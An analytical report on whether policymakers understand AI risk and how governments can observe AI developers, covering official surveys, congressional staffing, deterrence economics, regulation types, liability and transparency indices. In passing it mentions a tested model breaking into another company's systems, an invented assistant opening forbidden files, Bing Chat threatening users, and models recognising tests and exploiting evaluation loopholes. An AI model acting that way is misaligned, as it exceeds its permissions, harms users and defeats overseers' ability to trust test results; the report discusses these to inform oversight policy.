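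The sample was also unusual. The think tank invited 350 people through its professional networks, and 93 percent of those who answered had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. However, the survey closed just before news broke that a model OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems, so the same people might give more worried answers now.

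Many respondents wrote that the national security establishment underestimates the pace of AI. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one commented. The think tank may have reached an informed minority whose colleagues know much less, or officials may tend to assume that other officials are behind. Only a survey of those colleagues could show which explanation is right.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023. Across both years, 83 percent expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69 percent expected more misinformation, and 56 percent thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely. Only about 30 percent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, while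 just over half did not.

Most state legislators in a survey conducted before ChatGPT's release were worried about AI. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65 percent wanted to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait. When asked to choose, 73 percent called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than manageable. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

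Many of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a poll in March 2026 were undecided about AI policy. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, 38 percent were undecided about whether government should use AI more. Among Democrats, 73 percent wanted federal regulation, 7 percent wanted state regulation and the rest were undecided. Among Republicans, 40 percent wanted state regulation, 28 percent wanted federal regulation, 8 percent wanted none and 24 percent were undecided. These percentages would fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 8 percent would be two people.

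The best-known figures for Britain come from a YouGov poll of 108 members of Parliament in May 2023. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44 percent felt optimistic about AI, while only 23 percent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Britain has since hosted an international summit on AI safety and the 2024 general election replaced about half the House of Commons.

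The claim that policymakers do not know AI is dangerous is therefore false as a general statement. There is better support for the claim that many of them know little about AI and are aware of it. But this evidence is based on how informed officials feel, which may not reflect how much they know. A legislator who has read one alarming article may feel better informed than a specialist who follows the research closely.

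### What members of Congress say in public

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post from January 2026, describes an attempt to use AI models to collect public statements about AI from every member of Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for the statements, and GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risks to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their position. The search found no substantial quotes for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roughly 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously.

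This method is good at finding statements. It costs a few hundred dollars and covers everyone in the same way. Anyone can check the quotes it returns, and the researcher checked many of them and found few errors.

A missing quote is weak evidence that a member has said nothing about AI risk, because the search may have failed to find one. Small differences in score also mean little, because the researcher only spot-checked the scores and calls them noisy.

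Even a perfect record of statements would not show what members believe or how they will act. A commenter on the post who works in policy warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill to address it. The reverse also happens. The post describes Senator Elissa Slotkin as mostly concerned about losing a race with China, but two months later, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note, she introduced a bill to restrict the military's use of AI in lethal force, domestic spying and nuclear weapons.

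The count of 151 is probably out of date too. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a House roundtable in April at which members of both parties voiced fears about AI. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. So even legislators who ask experts directly may get a mixed answer.

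### How far officials are from scientists

Few surveys allow a direct comparison between officials and scientists. Pew asked experts and the public the same questions, but did not ask officials. Hatz and colleagues say that surveys of political elites are scarce, and knew of only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the national security survey, said at its launch that her institute had found this group very hard to reach.

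Jacobson and colleagues reused many questions from an earlier survey of experts and the public so that the answers could be compared. However, their article focuses on differences between the parties, and the answers are now more than four years old.

The gap between researchers' and security practitioners' estimates is easy to misjudge because the two groups answered different questions. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was 5 percent, while most of the practitioners' estimates for extinction were below 1 percent. But the researchers' question included outcomes in which humanity survives, and the practitioners considered only the next 50 years.

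On some risks, officials may be more worried than scientists. In the survey's optional section on chemical and biological weapons, 70 percent said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. Mauro quotes Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser at Johns Hopkins University, who was surprised by this result. She had found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Her impression comes from conversations, but it suggests that concern does not always start with scientists and reach officials late.

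### Awareness and capacity

An official can be aware that AI is risky but lack the capacity to judge a particular risk. That capacity requires the staff and skill to read a technical disclosure and decide what to do about it.

Suppose the company in the invented case reports that its retrained office assistant still opened forbidden files in 1 percent of test runs. A legislator who is aware of AI risk might find that worrying or reassuring. An office with the capacity to evaluate the figure would ask how many runs it came from, whether the model could tell that it was being tested, and how often customers would put the model in the same situation. If they did so a million times a day, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

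Congress has fewer staff to examine such questions than it had half a century ago. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that committee staffs were roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that expertise at the three agencies that do research, auditing and budget analysis for Congress had shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to defer less to federal agencies, and Noveck said this had shifted more of the work of regulating complex industries onto Congress.

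These figures suggest that Congress has less time and fewer analysts to spare for a difficult new subject. They describe general staffing and do not measure a loss of knowledge about AI, since today's AI systems did not exist in 1975.

Congress also used to have a body for this kind of work, the Office of Technology Assessment. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, the office was created in 1972 and produced about 750 reports over 23 years under a politically balanced board of legislators. Congress abolished it in the 1990s as part of a push for smaller government. It then cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money.

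Several efforts now provide some of the technical expertise that policymakers lack. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. The Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress place technical specialists in government offices, the Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff, and Stanford University runs an annual boot camp for congressional aides. Demand for this expertise is also growing quickly. By June 2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year.

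Germany has kept its parliamentary technology office, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT came out. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, can exceed normal civil service pay limits to attract specialists. The United States also has a testing centre, but its value to Congress depends partly on its independence.

About three-quarters of the security practitioners rated model testing as effective against catastrophic risks, more than for any other safeguard, but many also considered testing to be the weak point. In written answers, some said that the government has no independent way to test advanced models and must take companies' claims on faith. Respondents also saw no established process for turning a warning sign into a decision, so an official who understood a warning could have nowhere to report it.

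Briefings alone will not fix this, and the shortage is partly a choice. Kosar notes that Congress can fund its support agencies as it likes, but that voters tend to think it already has too many staff. In the survey of state legislators, support for building up government expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

### Who teaches legislators about AI

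Transformer reports that where Congress lacks independent advice, company-sponsored briefings fill the gap. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than the old technology office would cost in today's money, although Meta and Google also lobby on many subjects besides AI.

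Policymakers' ignorance about AI could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. One security practitioner warned that this ignorance gives companies openings "to shape policy in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest". Cybersecurity Dive featured this worry prominently in its report on the survey.

So far, this is evidence that informed people fear capture, but it does not measure capture. Measuring it would require comparing the votes of legislators who attended company briefings with those of similar legislators who did not. Companies also contradict each other. In September 2026, OpenAI supported talks in the Senate Commerce Committee that Anthropic was suspicious of, so a senator who met both would have heard two sides. Hearing from several companies helps less where their interests coincide, such as on how much they must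 disclose.

Legislators have to consult technology companies because much of the relevant knowledge exists nowhere else. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but also earns its revenue from selling chips. Other groups that educate legislators have their own aims. Critics say that some technology fellowships have close links to the industry, and campaign groups that warn about AI want particular laws. Legislators with capable staff can use advice from all of these groups and allow for their interests, while those without such staff have to choose whom to trust.

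### Why informed policymakers still disagree

The last part of the argument is that policymakers who understood the danger would regulate. A direct test would be to tell a randomly chosen group of officials what scientists believe, then compare their support for regulation with that of other officials. The closest experiment in these surveys is by Hatz and colleagues, who asked some local officials to think about children in their community who might live to 2100. This made no clear difference to whether they expected AI to be good or bad for the country. But the experiment gave them no scientific information, so it provides little evidence about whether briefings would increase support for regulation.

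The security practitioners were well informed by most standards, and most expected AGI within a decade. They were divided when asked to choose between speed and safety in developing AI: 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed.

They also differed over how much risk is worth taking. When asked what chance of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI, 35 percent chose a figure below 1 percent, 12 percent chose 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to say. Two well-briefed officials who both put the risk at 3 percent may well vote differently on the same bill if one will accept a 1 percent risk and the other 20 percent.

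Policymakers also disagree about how to respond to competition with China. *What Washington Says About AGI* lists 21 members of Congress as taking AGI seriously and describes seven of them as concerned mostly or only with losing the race. Those seven see the prospect of very powerful AI as a reason to build it first. Others see the rivalry as a reason for restraint. In the security survey, 54 percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 61 percent wanted arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

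Party affects which remedies people will accept, even when they agree about the problem. Hatz and colleagues found that local officials from both parties expected broadly similar effects from AI. In 2023, however, 84 percent of the Democrats and 68 percent of the Republicans wanted the government to regulate it. Among the state legislators, 67 percent of Democrats favoured formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight.

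In the local surveys, support for regulation rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023, while expectations about AI's specific effects up to 2050 showed no statistically significant change. An alternative analysis of those effects did find more pessimism, and the share of officials who thought AI would be bad for the country overall by 2100 rose from 35 to 55 percent. ChatGPT may have made a familiar worry feel urgent. The results give some support to the idea that attention leads to regulation, but the attention came from a product launch, and different officials answered each year.

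Economic interests can work for or against regulation. In 2019, Idaho's legislature unanimously passed a bill that opened the software courts use to assess defendants before trial to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. Jacobson and colleagues found that a trade group for bail insurers had played a central part in drafting it. Such software can encourage courts to release people without bail, which reduces the insurers' business. Economic interests can also make legislators more supportive of the AI industry. The forum post lists Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, among those taking AGI seriously. At the House roundtable in April 2026, he asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

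By September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were publicly discussing the risks and the need for regulation, so a lack of warning no longer plausibly explained why Congress still did not agree on what to do. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, favoured a "partnership" with the companies. Democrats, AI safety groups and Anthropic feared that the Senate talks would let the industry police itself.

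By July 2026, more than 125 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, interviewed the campaign's leader, Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords. Berger wants international regulation and guardrails, as well as serious investment in British AI so that the country depends less on American and Chinese models. These aims are compatible, but a government short of money or time may have to prioritise one. Backing the campaign does not commit parliamentarians to supporting a particular law. The House of Commons alone has 650 members, so most parliamentarians had not backed the campaign.

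### Caution as a judgement

Some policymakers know the arguments about AI risk and still think that regulating now would be a mistake. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whoever wrote that had heard of alignment and considered its risks, even if one thinks the conclusion reckless.

Others doubt the forecasts. Several of the security practitioners rejected AGI as a basis for policy, arguing that companies define it to suit their marketing and attract investment. Some had seen models fail badly in national security work. One believed that leaders had already focused too much on risk at the expense of innovation. If AI is less capable than its makers suggest, or if slowing its development would help a rival more than the public, a cautious legislator may be right to wait before regulating. Rules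 written for today's models might also be a poor fit for the next ones.

Ignorance still explains part of what governments do. According to the forum post, three of the members of Congress most concerned about AI safety have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster is a physicist, Ted Lieu studied computer science, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. All three are Democrats, so party may account for some of their concern. Information is also more likely to matter to people who have not made up their minds, such as the fifth of Democrats and quarter of Republicans in Ohio who did not know who should regulate AI.

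A sincere judgement can also rest on facts that the person making it cannot check. A minister deciding whether current models are too dangerous or safe enough to leave alone relies on test results, incident records and descriptions of safeguards that mostly come from AI companies.

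## Why regulation depends on what a government can observe

A government that depends on AI companies for facts when it writes a rule also depends on them when it enforces the rule. The case for compulsory disclosure starts from this dependence and has four premises. The first is that a rule changes what companies do only if someone can detect breaches or trace harms to their source. The second is that, with frontier AI, the facts that show whether a company has broken a rule arise inside the company. The third is that outsiders cannot reproduce those facts, and the fourth is that companies do not reliably volunteer them. If all four are true, a government that cannot observe what happens inside AI companies should not expect its laws to change much.

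### When breaking a rule pays

Economists have a standard way to express the link between detection and compliance, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a rule and would pay a penalty F if the regulator caught it, and let p be the chance of that happening. A company that cares only about money complies when

p × F ≥ G

Suppose a law requires two months of safety tests before a release, and a developer with a turnover of $20 billion a year would earn an extra $50 million by skipping them and launching ahead of a rival. A fine of 3 percent of turnover, the ceiling in the EU's AI Act for developers of general-purpose models, would be $600 million. The developer therefore complies only if it thinks the chance of being fined is at least about 8.3 percent (50 ÷ 600).

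If the law caps the fine at $1 million, no amount of inspection will deter a developer, because it would still come out $49 million ahead even if it were certain to be fined. If the cap applies to each violation, fines could deter it, but the regulator would have to prove 50 violations.

The answer depends on what happens after a regulator finds a breach. In the table, the gain stays at $50 million while the other assumptions change.

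| If the regulator detects the breach | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| The developer always pays $600 million | 8.3% |
| The developer pays $600 million half the time and otherwise nothing | 16.7% |
| The developer pays $60 million, a tenth of the maximum | 83% |
| The developer pays $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| The developer pays $1 million and loses $200 million of business | 25% |

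The last row adds reputation, which the basic formula leaves out. A scandal can cost a company far more than a small fine, so a law with weak penalties may still work if breaches become public. This also depends on detection, because customers can't punish a breach that nobody has discovered.

A developer that breaks the rule ten times, with a 5 percent chance of detection each time, has about a 40 percent chance of getting caught at least once. That deters little if the regulator fines only the breach it finds. If inspectors who find one breach then use old records to find the other nine, the expected fine for each breach rises from $30 million to about $240 million, well above the gain.

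The formula also assumes that the company knows it is breaking the rule. A developer whose model has an unnoticed fault isn't weighing gains against penalties. Larger fines might make it test more, to find such faults before the regulator does. They might also make it test less, so that its files contain nothing incriminating, unless the law penalises failing to look for faults.

Regulation does not depend entirely on what a government can observe, since companies obey many rules that nobody checks. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of how governments can make use of companies' own planning, point out that a food company known for making people ill will not stay in business long. They also expect managers to comply more readily with rules that their own organisation has written. These are good reasons to think that many AI developers would follow a sensible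 safety rule unprompted. But private and public interests overlap only partly, and competition can shrink the overlap. A developer that would spend two months on tests if its rivals did the same may not do so if it can't tell whether they are. Detection therefore matters most when a company has a strong reason to break the rule, and when other companies need reassurance that they are not the only ones complying.

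### Facts that arise inside companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives several examples of risks that begin out of public view. A model that tends to deceive people would probably acquire that tendency during training, before anyone outside the company has used it. Other risks come from the developer's conduct. A developer might guard a powerful technique so badly that a foreign government steals it, hire staff without checking whether they are likely to sabotage its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. Outsiders could test the released model without learning about any of this.

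The public can be very good at detecting faults in AI systems. When Microsoft released its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, users soon found that it sometimes became hostile and even threatened them. But *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind this behaviour. Users could see what the chatbot did, but couldn't find out whether the company had known beforehand or what it had changed afterwards. Bing Chat could only produce text, which limited the harm. Waiting for the public to discover a fault is a worse plan when the system can move money or operate machinery.

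There may also be dangers that nobody, including the developer, knows about. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. A developer's files might then contain a wrongly reassuring result, which would mislead a regulator who read them. This limits what access can achieve, but it doesn't refute the premise that developers usually learn about a model's dangers before anyone else does.

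### Whether outsiders could find out for themselves

Few outsiders can afford to check a frontier developer's claims by training their own model, whereas a chemist can check a manufacturer's claims by buying the product and analysing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that produce frontier systems, which can cost billions of dollars to produce.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known counterexample. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for very powerful AI, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1, its reasoning system. R1 was among the best in the world when it came out in January 2025, and a government laboratory could afford a training run at that price.

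But that figure covers one run and excludes the research and failed experiments from which DeepSeek learned what to run. A more basic problem is that a government that trained its own model would learn about models of that kind in general, but not whether a particular company had tested its own product, what the tests had found, or whether the safeguards were switched on. In the invented case of the office assistant that opened forbidden files, a government copy trained on different data might never have opened one. Public laboratories could therefore reduce scientific uncertainty about AI while leaving the information asymmetry between developers and regulators almost as large.

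Getting access to a model costs much less than reproducing it, because testers who can use the finished model, or download its weights where the developer publishes them, do not have to pay for training. If the developer keeps the model to itself, testers need the developer's permission or a law that requires access. The cost of training is therefore a reason to give regulators access, but it does little to show how much they could learn from that access.

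### What companies volunteer

AI developers have sometimes welcomed reporting requirements. The US Commerce Department proposed that companies building the most advanced systems report their safety test results and how they protect their models from theft. Winter and Bullock note that none of the affected AI companies objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often. The proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Some leading developers have gone further and asked for compulsory audits.

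However, it is easier for a developer to support a rule that binds everybody than to disclose alone. A developer that publishes its failures when its rivals do not gives journalists, litigants and competitors material only about itself. Coglianese and Lazer argue that companies in general usually understand better than the government how their conduct affects the public, but have no motive to reveal this.

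The law can even discourage companies from recording risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case, as a precedent for companies losing in court after discussing risks internally in writing. A cautious developer might respond by keeping its findings private, or by making sure that nobody records them, which would leave nothing for a regulator to find even with full access.

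Badly designed safety laws can have the same effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law's duties began only when a model showed some dangerous property, developers would have a reason not to look for it.

Some companies publish a great deal. But when a company reports only a few problems, a regulator cannot easily tell from outside whether the model is safe, the company ran few tests, or it chose carefully what to publish.

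### What each kind of rule requires a regulator to see

How much a regulator needs to observe depends on the type of rule. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish three types: technology-based rules, which govern methods; performance-based rules, which govern outcomes; and management-based rules, which govern how a company manages its own risks. The table applies their distinction to the office assistant.

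| Kind of rule | Example | What the regulator must know in advance | What the regulator must see afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Remove all passwords from the training data | Which methods work for every developer | Whether the company used the method |
| Outcomes | Open forbidden files in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks | How much failure is acceptable | The failure rate in real use |
| Management | Work out how the model could exceed its permissions, set limits, run tests, and record and correct failures | What a competent plan contains | The plan, the records, and whether staff follow the plan |

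A rule that requires particular methods suits an industry where companies work in similar ways and the technology is stable. Otherwise the regulator must keep finding out what works, and the required method can discourage companies from inventing a better one. Frontier AI has few companies, but their methods change quickly. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1, which got much of its ability from reinforcement learning and extra computation while answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that nearly all the other frontier developers soon copied the approach.

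A rule on outcomes lets companies choose their methods, but it works only if the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost. For the rule in the table, an inspector who wanted to be 95 percent sure that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 test runs without a single failure. A computer could easily do that many. It is harder to make the test tasks resemble what customers do and to prevent the model from recognising them as tests. For an outcome such as "does not help to cause a pandemic", the regulator has to act before the failure rate in use can be measured.

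Coglianese and Lazer find the case for management rules strongest where a regulator can neither measure outcomes easily nor specify methods that suit every company. Food safety is one of their examples. American meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a procedure known as "poke and sniff", which is poor at finding bacteria. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to identify the hazards at each stage of processing and the points where they could control those hazards. A company sets a limit for each point, checks that it stays within the limit, corrects the cause of any breach, and keeps records. It does not need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

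Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend this approach for AI in *Leashes Not Guardrails*. A leash lets a dog explore more freely than a guardrail does, but it protects other people only while someone is holding it. Their companion article, *Regulating Multifunctionality*, argues that general-purpose models can do too many things for one set of prescriptive rules to fit. It also raises doubts about outcome standards and liability, although both usually leave companies more flexibility.

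Management rules reduce what a regulator has to know in advance, but they make it rely heavily on records that the company writes. They can also leave companies with little oversight. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, and a state-authorised planner has to certify each plan. As Coglianese and Lazer describe the law, companies do not have to carry out their plans, and the public cannot read them. The planning may still help, because some managers will discover that they can save money by using fewer chemicals. Federal rules on chemical accidents are stricter, and let officials arrive unannounced to check that a plant has a suitable plan and is following it.

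The comparison with food also has a limit. Scientists know that heat kills bacteria, so a meat company can set a minimum cooking temperature and an inspector can check it with a thermometer. AI developers have no comparable instrument for measuring whether a model will deceive its users. The case for management rules depends on the company knowing better than the government how to control a danger. If neither knows, a diligent developer could follow an excellent plan and still miss a serious fault, though the regulator would at least have a record of what the developer had looked for.

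### Liability, insurance and rules on use

Perhaps governments don't need to inspect developers at all. If a developer has to pay for whatever harm its models cause, it has a reason to take sensible precautions, and it can choose them using knowledge that the government lacks, without having to share it. When something goes wrong, the victims' lawyers can get the relevant documents through the courts.

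This argument is convincing for many harms. Suppose a company's chatbot gives thousands of customers the wrong refund terms. The customers can show what it told them, a court can work out what they lost, and the company can afford to pay. If this keeps happening, the company will fix the chatbot or stop using it. An inspector at the developer's offices would add little. Ball and Ramakrishnan also note that many foreseeable abuses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal, so the authorities can pursue the people responsible.

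Liability works less well for rare catastrophes. Courts and companies learn from past cases, and there are none for a disaster that has never happened. Compensation also comes too late for anyone who has died. Harm may be hard to trace, too. An attacker could use one developer's model to find a security flaw and another's to exploit it, then delete the evidence. The victims would have to show that a model had made a difference and identify which company was responsible. Coglianese and Lazer observe that liability alone is sometimes too weak, especially for problems such as pollution.

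The damage may also exceed what a company can pay. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and one of its models might cause $1 trillion of damage. The developer could reduce the chance of this by one percentage point for $1 billion. This precaution would save society $10 billion on average, so it is worth taking. But the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so the precaution would save the developer only $500 million on average, half its cost. If victims could prove the cause in only one case in five, the developer's saving would fall to $100 million. A purely commercial developer would therefore not take the precaution, even if it knew all these figures.

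Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer could pay for damage that the developer could not. To set a price, the insurer would want to see the developer's test results and safeguards. Inspection would then fall to a private company with its own money at stake, which may well do it better than a short-staffed agency. The US Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with using insurers' engineers to check chemical plants. Insurance would probably work best for accidents common enough to leave a record of losses. Without that record, an insurer might set a price that was little better than a guess, or limit the payout so far that the worst damage was uninsured.

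Courts also depend on records, because they can order a company to hand over a safety assessment only if it made one. For this reason, Casper and colleagues treat documentation duties and liability as complementary, and suggest that courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of other developers. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025 provided for this.

Another option is to regulate how people use AI rather than how developers build it. A health regulator would check hospitals that use a model for diagnosis, and a banking regulator would check lenders that use one. This makes sense where the danger comes mainly from the setting, because those regulators can inspect the site and see what happens to patients or borrowers. It works much less well for faults that arise in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users generally can't detect such faults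 or do much about them, and may themselves be the victims if, for example, a model tries to defraud them.

Rules on use can also be more burdensome than rules on developers, because they cover many more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, under serious consideration until March 2025, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in important decisions about consumers. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

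One proposal is to regulate the companies that spend the most on AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as an illustrative threshold. Outsiders can check a company's spending more easily than the amount of computation used to train a model, because measuring computation requires deciding whether to count failed training runs or the computation that produced artificial training data. A computation threshold can also miss capable models. OpenAI's small o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but almost certainly used too little computation to cross the threshold in California's proposed safety law, SB 1047. A spending threshold, however, would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

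### Whether to wait for better evidence

Even a regulator with complete access would face the evidence dilemma over dangers that nobody fully understands. Waiting may leave society exposed, but Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures.

The case for waiting to regulate is partly that governments have predicted technology badly. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. SB 1047 would have become outdated even faster. The version the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and a few months later DeepSeek released a frontier model whose final training run apparently cost a small fraction of that. If the bill had become law, changing the figure would have required another bill. Mistakes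 in federal law are even harder to correct, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A rule can also do more harm than the risk it addresses. Winter and Bullock think that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented.

The case for acting early is that a danger may give no measurable sign until it is too late. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times, which helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth launch, when it was destroyed. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Even with a 5 percent risk of disaster on every launch, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 63 percent. A safety record is even less reliable for AI, because the next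 model may be more capable than any in the record.

Governments also need time to prepare. Winter and Bullock expect that recruiting specialists and setting up secure ways to handle companies' information will take years. A government that waits until the danger is unmistakable may have to act quickly with staff who do not understand what they are regulating, which could harm the industry too.

Some rules help a government learn about risks while it waits to decide on stricter ones. Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. When a government knows little about an ingredient, it may have good reason to postpone a ban, but it also has a reason to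 require the label. Casper and colleagues propose 15 process policies for AI that a government can adopt without first deciding which dangers are real, including registering frontier models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and having independent parties check developers' assessments.

Winter and Bullock are more optimistic but recommend similar policies. They believe that new technologies usually benefit society, oppose strict limits on AI for now, and want governments to spend almost without limit on being ready to regulate. They want companies to publish information that is not sensitive and report the rest to a government office that can protect it. They think this would be little work for companies, and say the lapsed Commerce Department rule would have amounted to about five companies each sending one email every few months. That understates the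 work, since someone has to run the tests described in the email, but large developers already run many of them.

Critics complain that demands for evidence favour whoever controls it, and evidence-first policies answer that complaint. Casper and colleagues describe how industries delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change by insisting that the science was not yet good enough. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". With AI, the demand for evidence could become circular. If a government may demand a developer's files only after someone has shown that the developer's models are dangerous, and the proof is in those files, the government will never see them.

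However, people who ask for more evidence are often right that it is missing, whatever their motives. Casper and colleagues criticise an essay by 17 researchers, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, for making this demand too vaguely. But the passage they quote asks for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. The essay also called for incident reporting and monitoring, although it did not say what regulators should do about either. The two sides are fairly close in substance. It is better to judge people who ask for more evidence by whether they support the rules that would produce it.

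Information rules can also entrench mistakes. The EU's AI Act applies many of its duties to individual models rather than to the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock report that it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one, and the regulator cannot change this part of the law. They favor letting agencies update such definitions, but acknowledge that agencies answer less directly to voters than legislatures do.

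Some companies fear that disclosure will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were necessary, and that a democracy should not need protection from such information. Their argument is mostly persuasive, but it assumes that policymakers will interpret the information correctly. The developer that searches hardest for faults will probably report the most, and a careless reader could conclude that its models are the worst.

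Whether a government should gather evidence before regulating depends on how likely reports are to be accurate and arrive in time, as well as on how much they cost. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance that a new type of model will cause $100 billion of damage, and could prevent this with a rule that costs the economy $5 billion. Doing nothing costs $10 billion on average, so the rule is worth having. A reporting law that costs $50 million might be better still. If it has an 80 percent chance of exposing a real danger in time to pass the rule, the average total cost is $2.45 billion. If the chance is 40 percent, the average is $6.25 billion, which is more than the rule costs, so the government should pass the rule at once. The break-even point is about 53 percent. These figures are invented and ignore false alarms.

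Governments can shorten the delay by deciding beforehand what they will do. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which a legislature writes now but which take effect only after a specified event, such as a model showing dangerous skills in a test. Such rules might also help with a problem the American security practitioners described, the lack of an established way to turn a warning sign into a decision. But the developer would still be the first to know that the event had occurred, and would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

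## What AI developers keep secret and why

Developers keep much more than alarming test results to themselves, and a team of academics has tried to measure how much. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they tell the public about their main general-purpose model. ("Foundation model" is another name for such a model.)

### How open the companies are

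The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company tested it. The remaining 36 concern what happens once people are using it. A company gets a point for each question on which it has published enough detail.

The team invited 23 companies to write a report answering the questions. Seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. That was half as many as the year before. One company that did not write a report said it was not really an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team then used public documents to write reports on six more companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time.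 Companies could then correct their reports or publish more information, and these changes raised the average score by almost 10 points.

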